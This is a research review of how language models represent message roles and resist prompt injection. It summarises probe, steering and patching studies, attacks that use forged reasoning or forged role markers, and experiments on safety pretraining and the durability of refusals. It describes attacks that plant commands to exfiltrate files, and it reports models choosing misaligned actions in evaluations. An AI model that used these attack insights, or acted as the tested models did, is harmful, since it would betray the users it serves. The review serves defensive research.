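Poor data explains these failures at least as well as the timing of the training does. In each training set, some cue other than the role gave the right answer, and the same examples would have been just as ambiguous in pretraining. Several of the failures also shrank when researchers changed the examples but not the training stage, as with the swapped messages and the varied injection positions. Similarly, the tasks that Guo and colleagues included in IH-Challenge to penalise over-refusal did reduce it.

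Changing the training method may not remove shortcuts if the data stay the same. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) studied a different skill, reasoning about what other people believe, and found that the effects of shortcuts persisted under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It identified the dataset as the root cause.

Timing could still influence which shortcut a model learns. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models are very good at marking the first tokens of a text, partly because they tend to direct a lot of attention there. Role markers are much rarer in pretraining data, so the mechanisms for using them may be weaker. Fine-tuning would then favour position when position and role lead to the same answer, because the model can already use position. The researchers offer this as a guess, and testing it would require models pretrained on different amounts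 of text with role markers.

The guess also explains only some of the findings. In the first Llama experiment, the model relied on the type of task before it relied on position, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the short training prompts. An ability to mark the beginning of the input also doesn't explain why some models learned to ignore its end. They learned this because the injections in their training data always came last.

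## How models represent roles internally

A model that follows an instruction in a web page may have mistaken the page for a message from the user, or it may have correctly identified the text as tool output and obeyed it anyway. The model's answer doesn't show which happened, so Ye and colleagues examined its activations, the numbers it computes for each token, to try to find out. They attribute this behavior to role confusion, in which the model represents untrusted text as belonging to the trusted role it resembles and so gives it that role's authority. The timing claim, that older cues to who is speaking outweigh the tags a model learns about later, depends on something like role confusion.

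### Probes that learn only the tag

Because tags and style go together in ordinary conversations, Ye and colleagues trained their linear probes on text that had no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two public collections of pretraining text and made five copies of each, one inside each set of tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. The copies differed only in their tags, so the probes could not use wording to tell the roles apart.

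The probe could have used position to tell roles apart, since some models always place the answer after a block of reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore added random filler so that the passage started equally far into the input for every role. They also left the tag tokens out of the training data, so the probe had to detect a tag's effect on the words inside it.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. At a given layer, it takes a token's activation vector h and computes the probability of each role r as

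P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training fits a vector w and a number b for each one. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's Userness, and name the others in the same way. If there were only two roles and the user score exceeded the tool score by 2, Userness would be 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent.

These probabilities always add up to one, so the probe has to divide the total among the roles it was trained on, even for text unlike its training data. As a check, Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also worked on real conversations. In a conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b, the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent on the reasoning measure, while the user's messages averaged 3 per cent and the answers 5 per cent. But tags and style indicate the same role in a normal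 conversation, so this check can't show which of them the probe responds to.

### Style against tags

Ye and colleagues then changed the tags so that they no longer matched the style of the text. The reasoning still averaged 83 per cent on the reasoning measure when they removed every tag from the gardening conversation, and 85 per cent when they put the whole conversation inside user tags.

They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations, this time placing everything inside tool tags. The table shows the average readings for the messages people had written.

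| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. Assistant-style text was even less sensitive, scoring 85 to 98 per cent Assistantness inside tool tags. Since the probes had learned only the effect of tags, this means style shifts a model's activations in the same direction as a tag does, but further.

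The probe measures only the directions that best separate tags around web text, so the model may still represent the tag in another direction. A probe trained on user-style text inside both kinds of tag might find that direction.

The confusion was also less complete in a more realistic setting. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks that hid a command in a web page an agent had fetched. The command averaged 51 per cent Userness and 33 per cent Toolness, so the model represented it as something between the two. The newsletter request on the composting page might fall in a similar range.

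### The system role and position

The internal signal for system text weakens with distance from the start of the input, and Ye and colleagues found that it depended more on position than on the tag. They took 200 conversations without tags, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens from the start. Systemness, their measure of the signal, approached 100 per cent for untagged text at the beginning but averaged 5 per cent for the real system message.

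Ye and colleagues used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which instruction would win in 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from *Control Illusion*. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.74, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with one outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case with the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and prompt length alone gave 0.59.

All of this comes from gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and colleagues warn that companies train the system role in very different ways. The finding also fits the timing claim poorly. Ordinary web text has no system messages, so the model probably learned in post-training that system text comes first. If so, position outweighs the tag even though the model learned both cues late. Wang and colleagues guess that pretraining makes models good at marking the first tokens, which could still explain this result.

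### Role confusion and attack success

To test whether role confusion predicts successful attacks, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a command to send out a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 framings. Some attributed the command to the user, some to another role, and some gave no source. The researchers measured Userness on the words of the command alone.

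Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24 per cent of the set, but all of the 5 per cent with the highest Userness. Attacks succeeded in 2 per cent of trials in the lowest Userness band and 70 per cent in the highest.

The claimed source could have produced this pattern by itself, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with both factors:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if attributed to the user) − 0.64 (if attributed to a tool).

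With the claimed source held constant, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. The probe therefore provides information that the claimed source doesn't.

Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern for an attack that uses forged reasoning. The attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on average against six models that resisted nearly all standard attacks. When 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b were grouped by their reading for reasoning, success rose from 9 per cent in the lowest band to 90 per cent in the highest.

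However, gpt-oss-20b is unusually vulnerable. In a separate agent test, ordinary injections succeeded 26 per cent of the time against it and at most 2 per cent of the time against the other models. The others included gpt-oss-120b, which represented user-style text in tool tags as 85 per cent user text. A model can evidently confuse roles and still refuse an injected command, perhaps because it recognises a familiar attack.

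#### A test on two other models

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted version of the role probes on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They measured Systemness instead of Userness and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts. If role confusion helps attacks succeed, the probe should separate harmless prompts from successful attacks better than from failed ones.

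It did, with an AUROC on Qwen of 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On Gemma, the values were 0.802 and 0.757. Another signal, which measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's task to the untrusted text, had a higher AUROC on successful attacks, at 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma.

Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack may explain some of these results. Some of their successful attacks were also revisions of ones that had failed, including 234 of the 569 for Gemma. The results support a link between role readings and attack success beyond gpt-oss-20b, but less clearly than the trials with a fixed command.

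### The dispute over cause

The probe's role reading can predict whether an attack succeeds without measuring what causes the success. Mogford, a professional red-teamer who attacks AI systems to test them, compared the probe to a thermometer, which can show that a patient is ill, although cooling it doesn't cure the patient. In a 2026 LessWrong post, he reported reproducing the direction of the main results with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. He then tried to change the role reading without changing the text.

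#### Steering and patching

Mogford first used steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs. He paired each of 16 harmful questions with a forged-reasoning attack that often worked and a reworded version that usually failed. Steering along the probe's direction changed the probe's reading but barely affected the model's behaviour. Even when he brought both versions to a reading of about 93 per cent, the original attacks succeeded 75 per cent of the time and the reworded ones 25 per cent.

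Mogford withdrew the claim that this showed the reading to be a by-product, after a positive control led him to conclude that his steering was too weak to test anything. For the control, he built a direction from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed the outcome if steering worked at all in his setup. Steering failed attacks towards success lowered their success rate from 25 to 19 per cent, when it should have raised it. Steering successful attacks towards refusal lowered theirs only from 75 to 62 per cent.

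He then tried activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of a model with activations from another. When he put the reworded attack's activations into a run of the original attack, the success rate fell from 75 to 25 per cent. But a random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so the effect couldn't be attributed to roles.

Mogford still thinks two findings favour the by-product explanation. About 95 per cent of the difference between the two versions' activations lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe no longer predicted success when he analysed each version separately. These findings are at most suggestive because they come from 16 questions and one model.

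#### The reply

charlescye replied that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the model's role representation, so steering along them needn't change behaviour. He added that his team's own early steering results had looked good but hadn't proved robust. In his view, the best evidence for causation is the set of agent trials, where the command was fixed and only the framing varied.

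charlescye's argument borrows the method of instrumental variables from economics. When researchers can't manipulate a suspected cause directly, they vary something that influences it and observe whether the outcome changes. In this case, the researchers varied the framing, the suspected cause is role confusion, and the outcome is whether the attack succeeds. They measured role confusion before the attack succeeded or failed, so the outcome can't have affected the measurement. A hidden factor that caused both the measured role confusion and the attack's success would have to change with the real tag when the content stays the same, change with the claimed source, and influence whether the model complies. He argues that anything with these properties is the role representation or part of it.

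The trials establish that framing affects success, because the command never changed and the researchers paired framings with pages at random. But the method also assumes that framing affects success only through role confusion, and the regression gives some reason to doubt this. At the same level of Userness, attributing the command to the user rather than the assistant still multiplied the odds of success by about 2.3 (e^0.84). The probe may be an imperfect measure of role confusion, as would be expected from charlescye's account. Or framing may also work in another way, such as by making the command stand out from the page.

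Mogford's results don't refute the argument. His experiments used the forged-reasoning attack, and charlescye concedes that the evidence there is less clear because rewording changes many things at once. Failing to change a model's behaviour by steering along a direction is also weak evidence that the underlying representation doesn't cause that behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations whether it would obey the system or the user in a conflict, with 97 per cent accuracy when the two outcomes were equally common. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the wording style were 80 per cent accurate. But in a test on four kinds of conflict, steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system only from 13.2 to 15.6 per cent. Steering along the average of four other probe directions, one for each kind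 of conflict, raised it to 53.0 per cent.

#### Steering with a different direction

Participants in a July 2026 research programme tried steering in the agent setting instead, and reported the results on LessWrong. They recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations on the same command, attributed once to the user and once to a tool, and used the average difference as their steering direction. Adding it to commands attributed to a tool raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80 per cent, much more than random directions did. Subtracting it from commands attributed to the user reduced success to almost zero.

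Because the text stayed the same, this is the strongest evidence so far that the model's representation of the command affects whether the model complies. The evidence comes from one model and one command, with 50 trials at each strength. The direction also contains every difference between the two framings, so it may include something besides role, such as how much the command resembles a real request.

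Role confusion can't explain every successful injection, even if it causes some of them. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had detected an injection. In 47.0 per cent of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. More accurate role tags might not fix this, because the problem is how the model responds to a risk it has already recognised.

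### When the tag is the stronger cue

In Ye and colleagues' tests, the readings depended mostly on style, but tags can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an attack's success depends on real role tokens. They used injections with forged role markers. A server can pass each marker to the model either as a single reserved token or as several ordinary tokens. The characters are the same either way, so any difference in success must come from the tokens.

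Splitting a marker into ordinary tokens also makes the input longer. To control for this, Zhan and colleagues made a third version that kept the reserved tokens but split some ordinary words elsewhere, until the two versions had the same length. They then calculated

Δ = ASR(reserved tokens, matched length) − ASR(ordinary tokens),

where ASR is the attack success rate. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the gap was between 39 and 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B it was only 8 points, because the model worked out from the text in its reasoning that a new message had begun. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the gap grew to 50 points.

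The effect depended on the reserved token's own embedding. When Zhan and colleagues replaced it with the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker, the attack didn't regain its strength. Post-training can therefore give a single embedding a lot of influence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models barely use tags because they learned them late.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Ye and colleagues left a real tool tag around the text and measured how the model represented the words inside. Zhan and colleagues added markers that appeared to end the tool text and begin a new message. A model could respond strongly to such markers and still rely on style to interpret the text between them.

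### Before and after instruction tuning

All these role readings come from post-trained models, so they can't show when the models learned to represent roles. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In their main experiments, they first located where in the network an intervention can change the model's decision.

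#### Causal activation patching

Wen and colleagues gave models the role of a customer-service agent who discusses only one company's products, and sent user messages that tried to override this role. They sorted the responses into those that complied with the attack and those that resisted it. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token across all resistant runs. They then reran each successful attack, replaced the activation at one layer with that layer's resistant average, and let the model continue. The flip rate is the share of these runs that changed from compliance to resistance.

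In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, patching had little effect up to layer 18. The flip rate then rose sharply and peaked at 91.7 per cent at layer 24. In four other models, the peak also came well past the middle of the network. Patching only layer 24's attention or only its feed-forward network flipped 21.4 per cent of cases. Wen and colleagues conclude that the layer passes on a decision that earlier layers have built up.

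Their method passed the control that Mogford's had failed. The researchers tested it on prompts where the model resisted in some sampled responses but not in others. Patching in the resistant average raised the chance of resistance from 57 to 93 per cent, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 15 per cent.

The method worked less well outside this setting. On two public collections with more varied attacks, the highest flip rate was about 12 per cent. For injections hidden in retrieved text, patching did no better than a random change, although in a smaller pilot a cleaner average taken from direct attacks flipped 95.5 per cent of 44 cases. In tool-using agents, patching had no more effect than random noise at any layer. Those agents resemble the composting example more closely than the customer-service test does.

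#### Qwen3-4B and its base model

Wen and colleagues gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B the same prompts in the same format. They trained a linear classifier on each model's first-layer activations to distinguish 300 injections from 60 ordinary questions. They also measured how often each model complied, and how far apart its average layer-32 activations were when it complied and when it didn't.

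| Model | Separation at layer 1 (AUROC) | Distance at layer 32 | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 72.5 | 0.65 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 126.0 | 0.28 |

Wen and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining builds the representation of attacks and post-training suppresses compliance with them. This interpretation would support the first premise of the timing argument, that models get their cues from pretraining.

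A perfect score at layer 1 proves little, because injections and ordinary questions use different words and the first layer has done hardly any processing. When Wen and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned model with harmless questions that contained attack-like vocabulary, the layer-1 score fell to 0.888, while the layer-24 score was 0.993. The layer-1 classifier also caught only 13.3 per cent of attacks with altered spelling, while the layer-24 classifier caught them all. Wen and colleagues report these harder tests only for the instruction-tuned model, so the base model may have represented little more than suspicious vocabulary.

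The comparison also doesn't test whether the model distinguishes between sources, because the injections and the ordinary questions both arrived as user messages. The classifier therefore learned to recognise a kind of content rather than a role. Recognising an attack is also different from resisting it. Gupta and Tembey tested a detector trained on the presence of injections, and on Qwen it was much better at separating failed attacks from harmless prompts (a score of 0.898) than at separating successful attacks from them (0.637).

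The change in behaviour matters at least as much as the early separation. Post-training cut compliance with the attacks by more than half, even though any first-layer cues from pretraining were still available. This is evidence against a strong version of the timing claim, that late training can hardly affect what a model does. The weaker version is still plausible, since the tuned model complied with 28 per cent of the attacks.

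Wen and colleagues tested only one model, with four billion parameters, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Post-training also combines many kinds of data, and they did not isolate the part that produced the resistance. The base model's 65 per cent is hard to interpret because a model that only continues text may carry out the latest request without weighing it against the system message.

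Zhan and colleagues also found a large effect of post-training when they compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several models. In every pair, the instruction-tuned version had a stronger preference for reserved role markers over the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens. Unlike the layer-1 result, this finding concerns the markers themselves, and it suggests that models acquire much of their response to role markers in post-training.

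## Whether earlier training makes control more durable

Most controlled comparisons of early and late training concern refusing harmful requests, not instruction hierarchies. They mainly test whether further training erodes a behaviour more easily when the model learned it late, which is one of the four meanings of "weaker". They apply to hierarchies only by analogy, because a model can refuse a request because of its content without considering who made it.

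### Source labels in pretraining

A direct test needs a model that learned to rank sources during pretraining. Searches of published work in December 2026 found no public model pretrained with source labels, although one may exist. Embedding-based labels, such as those of Zverev and colleagues, are added during fine-tuning. Labelled text is scarce even for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had to build their own examples because neither general instruction data nor existing injection datasets record where each passage came from.

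Some researchers include source information in pretraining to make it more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document's web address comes before its text for the first 90 per cent of training. The last 10 per cent omits the addresses so that the finished model works without them. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that with detailed labels of this sort, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the performance that ordinary pretraining reached after 100 billion. An address helps the model predict what kind of text will follow, but this training doesn't teach the model to give one address more authority than another.

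*FineInstructions* (2026) describes pretraining on up to 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers that a program generated from web documents. A model trained this way sees instructions from the beginning, but each example has only one instruction and one answer, so no example shows an instruction from one source outranking an instruction from another.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closest to using a role tag in pretraining. About 10 per cent of the documents contain a short first-person comment in the voice of the intended assistant, and a special token marks where that voice begins. The same token later marks the assistant's turns in conversation. It separates the assistant's words from everyone else's but doesn't rank the other speakers. Using this token in post-training instead of a standard chat format had only a small effect. Matching the content and style of the post-training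 answers to the comments mattered much more for the model's choices in moral dilemmas.

### Shallow alignment and benign fine-tuning

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that post-training is shallow to earlier work on refusals. In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues found that the effects of safety training are often limited to the first few tokens of a response. On this account, post-training mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal. After that, the model's predictions stay close to what they would have been without safety training, so an update that changes the opening can undo much of the protection.

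Other work from the same period found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, and that as few as ten harmful examples could remove them. This led to a standard test, benign fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model on something like mathematics problems and then measure its refusals again. The test resembles a customer adapting a model to a business task.

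An instruction hierarchy may not be shallow in the same way. A model's opening words largely determine whether it refuses, but an agent could summarise the composting page properly for several hundred tokens and then recommend the newsletter. To resist the injected request, the model has to apply the ranking throughout its answer.

### A warning tag in pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the closest analogue to an early role tag, a warning tag meaning "potentially unsafe content", in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers used classifiers to score web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They inserted the tag, a special token, only in unsafe passages, at random positions and at a rate of 5 per cent of the passage's length.

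They also rewrote moderately unsafe documents in the data to explain the risks, turned the worst ones into conversations in which one speaker refuses a request, and adapted those conversations into moral lessons. After pretraining, every model received the same kind of instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals.

Because the model learns to predict the tag, the tag's probability can serve as a warning during generation. A decoding method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half that make the tag most likely to come next. If four continuations give the tag probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, SafeBeam drops the last two, even if they are the most likely continuations, and chooses between the first two by ordinary likelihood.

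After instruction tuning, nearly every harmful request failed, whatever the pretraining. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with the tag from pretraining then carried out about 8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with about 30 per cent for a model with standard pretraining, where the tag was added only in instruction tuning.

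This comparison probably overstates the effect of the tag's timing. The 8 per cent figure matches the result for the full method, which includes all the other changes to the pretraining data. The late version had "standard pretraining", so it presumably lacked those changes as well as the tag. A separate experiment added them one at a time. The attack success rates after the mathematics training were as follows.

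| Pretraining data | Attack success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8 |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8 |
| With rewritten unsafe documents | 33.6 |
| With refusal conversations as well | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0 |
| Full method, including the warning tag | 8.4 |

Without the tag, the other changes lowered the rate from 38.8 to 20.0 per cent. In the early version, adding the tag lowered it further to 8.4 per cent, a 58 per cent reduction. If the late version started from raw web data, the tag lowered its rate from 38.8 to about 30 per cent, a 23 per cent reduction. The tag still seems to have had a larger effect when introduced early, but timing explains only part of the 22-point gap. The early version was also trained on the tag again during instruction tuning, so the experiment compares training on it twice with training on it once.

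Training on only the safest documents made the model less durable than training on raw web data, as the second row of the table shows. This matters for any attempt to protect a model by controlling its training data. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

### The best time to start

Sam and colleagues tested whether control is most durable when safety data is introduced from the first token. Using the same interventions and model size, they pretrained four models on 600 billion tokens each and introduced the interventions after 0, 20, 60 or 100 per cent of those tokens. Until then, each model saw only documents rated safe. The 100 per cent model therefore never received the interventions in pretraining, but it had the same safety training as the others afterwards.

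The best starting point depended on the test and the decoding method.

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Optimised attacks | No noticeable difference | 20 or 60 per cent |

Under ordinary decoding, introducing safety data at the earliest point was never clearly the best choice. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules from safety data. SafeBeam depends on the model using its tag reliably, and an earlier start gives the model longer to learn what the tag means.

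A later start also means less safety data. Models that start the interventions 20 per cent of the way through pretraining train with them for 480 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for those that start at 60 per cent. More data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't explain the whole pattern, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of timing. Earlier starts didn't reduce general ability. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks ranged from 35.6 to 37.2 per cent, and the model with the earliest start scored highest.

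The researchers also used linear probes on the models' last layer to distinguish safe from harmful text. Starting earlier made the two easier to separate, especially with the warning tag, but the model with the clearest separation was not the safest under ordinary decoding. Role probes call for the same caution, because a model that represents roles more distinctly does not necessarily rank them more reliably.

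#### The last text before post-training

An experiment on the end of pretraining gave the opposite result to "the earlier, the better". In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with a billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six copies then received the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse, followed by the same preference optimisation for helpfulness.

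The copies behaved almost identically after instruction tuning. To measure what the next stage removed, Lu and colleagues defined refusal erosion as

E = R(after instruction tuning) − R(after preference optimisation),

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. The copy that had finished on web text lost 32.2 percentage points, and the one that had finished on safety text lost 24.0. The difference of 8.2 points is the protection that the safety text provided, and it can't be due to a higher starting point, because that copy began no higher.

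The order of training mattered even more. The researchers trained two further copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points over three sets of requests, while the copy trained on it first lost 35.9 points, about as much as copies trained without safety text. In the second case, the 500 million tokens of ordinary text that followed removed most of the safety text's protective effect.

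The pattern also appeared under reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained two copies to calculate greatest common divisors, both reached about 59 per cent accuracy. During this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy that had finished on web text and by 6.1 points in the one that had finished on safety text.

The protection shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of the whole. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Keeping the proportion at 1 per cent after 4 trillion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful the outputs were,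 so the remaining effect was a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

The results of Sam and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues still support the claim that the data a model is trained on before post-training can affect how well it keeps a behaviour taught in post-training. They don't support the stronger claim that whatever a model learns first lasts longest.

### Values and refusals

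Early training may do more for a model's general dispositions than for its refusals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves better if its training text describes AI systems behaving well. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining. For one model, about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts responsibly.

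The researchers then asked both models questions with one aligned and one misaligned choice, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The base model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with the added documents. On questions drawn from textbooks, for which they had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

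Much of the difference remained after post-training. After identical instruction tuning and preference optimisation, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent. However, the post-training data focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the AI's own conduct, which may be why the disposition persisted. Post-training that addressed the AI's conduct might have closed more of the gap.

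The documents also worked almost as well when they were added late in training. A model given them throughout training chose the misaligned action in 13.2 per cent of cases after post-training. A model given about a tenth as many, all in the last 1 per cent of base model training, did so in 15.2 per cent. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford repeated runs, so the two-point difference may be due to chance.

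*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found a larger benefit from starting early, in a more closely matched comparison. One model saw the assistant's comments from the first token. Another saw the same comments only during midtraining, with the original documents included as context but not trained on again, so both models learned from the same total text. A third model saw the comments at both points. All three received the same post-training.

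In moral dilemmas that the training never covered, the early version of the larger model (3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens) chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining version. For the smaller model (1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens), the difference was only about 4 points. The early version also did better at following the written principles behind the comments, by 14 points on the harder questions for the larger model. These results came from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed answers, so they may not predict how a model would act as an agent.

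The early version's advantage didn't extend to jailbreaks. All the versions with comments resisted them better than ordinary models, but the midtraining version did at least as well as the early one. Adding safety examples to the post-training data also sharply reduced attack success, though going beyond 5 per cent of the total reduced it only slightly further. These examples had little effect on choices in the dilemmas.

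Further training also affected the two abilities differently. After the finished models were trained on 60,000 chemistry examples, direct harmful requests succeeded between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2 per cent. An early start gave no clear protection. Choices in the dilemmas also got worse, but the versions with an early start kept their lead. An instruction hierarchy could resemble either ability. Being conscientious about the user's wishes is closer to a value, while rejecting a command because it came from a tool is a more specific habit, like refusal.

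The chemistry result conflicts with Maini and colleagues' finding that refusals were durable, perhaps because early data protects only the behaviour it directly demonstrates. Maini and colleagues put refusals in the pretraining text, whereas *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used comments on documents and taught refusals afterwards. The later training also differed, which could explain the conflict too.

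### Preserving behaviour after pretraining

The evidence suggests that improvements in post-training can limit the erosion of trained behaviour. In the chemistry experiment, adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training data to the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2 per cent for every model. This remedy, called replay, depends on someone including the old examples whenever the model is trained further.

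Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, also found that the effects of post-training alone could survive benign fine-tuning under some conditions. Their method teaches a model to check itself as it writes. They divided pretraining documents into segments of about 100 words and inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each one. After an unsafe verdict, they added a token that ends the text. They compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned this habit in both pretraining and post-training with one that learned it only in post-training.

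Both models remained robust after fine-tuning on mathematics. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model that had learned the habit only in post-training quickly lost it, while the model that had learned it in both stages kept it much longer. Pretraining also gave the second model far more practice at judging text, so the comparison mixes the effect of starting early with that of additional data. The model trained in both stages recognised 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 per cent for the other, although its precision was slightly lower. The gap in judging text narrowed as model size increased, up to the 4 billion parameters that the researchers tested.

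Much of this durability came from two measures that the model's provider controlled, and that someone who downloads an open model can omit. During fine-tuning, the researchers added about 30 examples from the original post-training data. When they ran the model, they also inserted the token that begins a verdict, so the model didn't have to generate it to start checking. Without them, the unsafe compliance rate of the model trained at both stages rose from 0 to 20.75 per cent after benign fine-tuning, and from 7.00 to 79.50 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

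#### Passing durability to another model

A model can also acquire some durability from another model's pretraining. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used the safety-pretrained model of Maini and colleagues as a teacher for SmolLM2-1.7B, a student with the same architecture and ordinary pretraining. The student writes a response, and the teacher indicates how likely it would have made each possible next token at every point. Training minimises

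D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

added up over the positions in the response, where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose the student is equally likely to continue with a harmful word or a refusal, while the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The penalty at that position is about 1.6, and it falls to zero if the student adopts the teacher's probabilities. A second term in the loss preserves the student's general abilities.

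The table shows average attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, and average scores on four tests of general ability, all in per cent.

| Model | Attacks before | Attacks after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.42 |
| Student with ordinary safety post-training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| Student corrected by a safety-post-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.12 |
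| Student imitating the safety-pretrained teacher's own responses | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| Student corrected by the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |

The students looked similar before the mathematics training, but only the one corrected by a safety-pretrained teacher kept most of its safety afterwards. That student had ordinary pretraining, so a model can get some of the benefit without early safety training of its own. Correction by a teacher that had learned safety only in post-training gave no such protection, and neither did imitating the safety-pretrained teacher's responses.

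The teacher is less impressive than its attack rates suggest, because it scored only 26.6 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. The student with ordinary post-training scored 49.6 per cent. Maini and colleagues had found that safety data barely changed general ability, so the two models probably differ in more than safety pretraining. A weaker model may also be less able to give a harmful answer.

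Transfer was only partial for larger students from another model family. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded 11.9 per cent of the time against a distilled Llama-3-8B and 16.7 per cent against one with ordinary safety post-training. When at least 20 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 student was no safer than the ordinary one. The teacher remained much safer than both, which is some evidence that distillation didn't reproduce everything pretraining contributed.

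### Resisting training and resisting text

Most of the evidence that earlier training makes control more durable comes from tests of fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. Prompt injection changes only the input, for example through a command planted on a web page. When Maini and colleagues report attack success after benign fine-tuning, the "attack" is often just a plain harmful request. An instruction hierarchy could therefore remain intact after a customer fine-tunes the model on mathematics and still fail against a well-designed injection.

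Early training can make refusals more durable and help a model resist hostile text, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Li and colleagues easily bypassed the safety training of Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model by attacking its input. In the timing experiment, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well optimised attacks worked under ordinary decoding. However, Li and colleagues also found that a model resisted hostile inputs better when it learned to check itself in both stages than when it learned to do so only in post-training.

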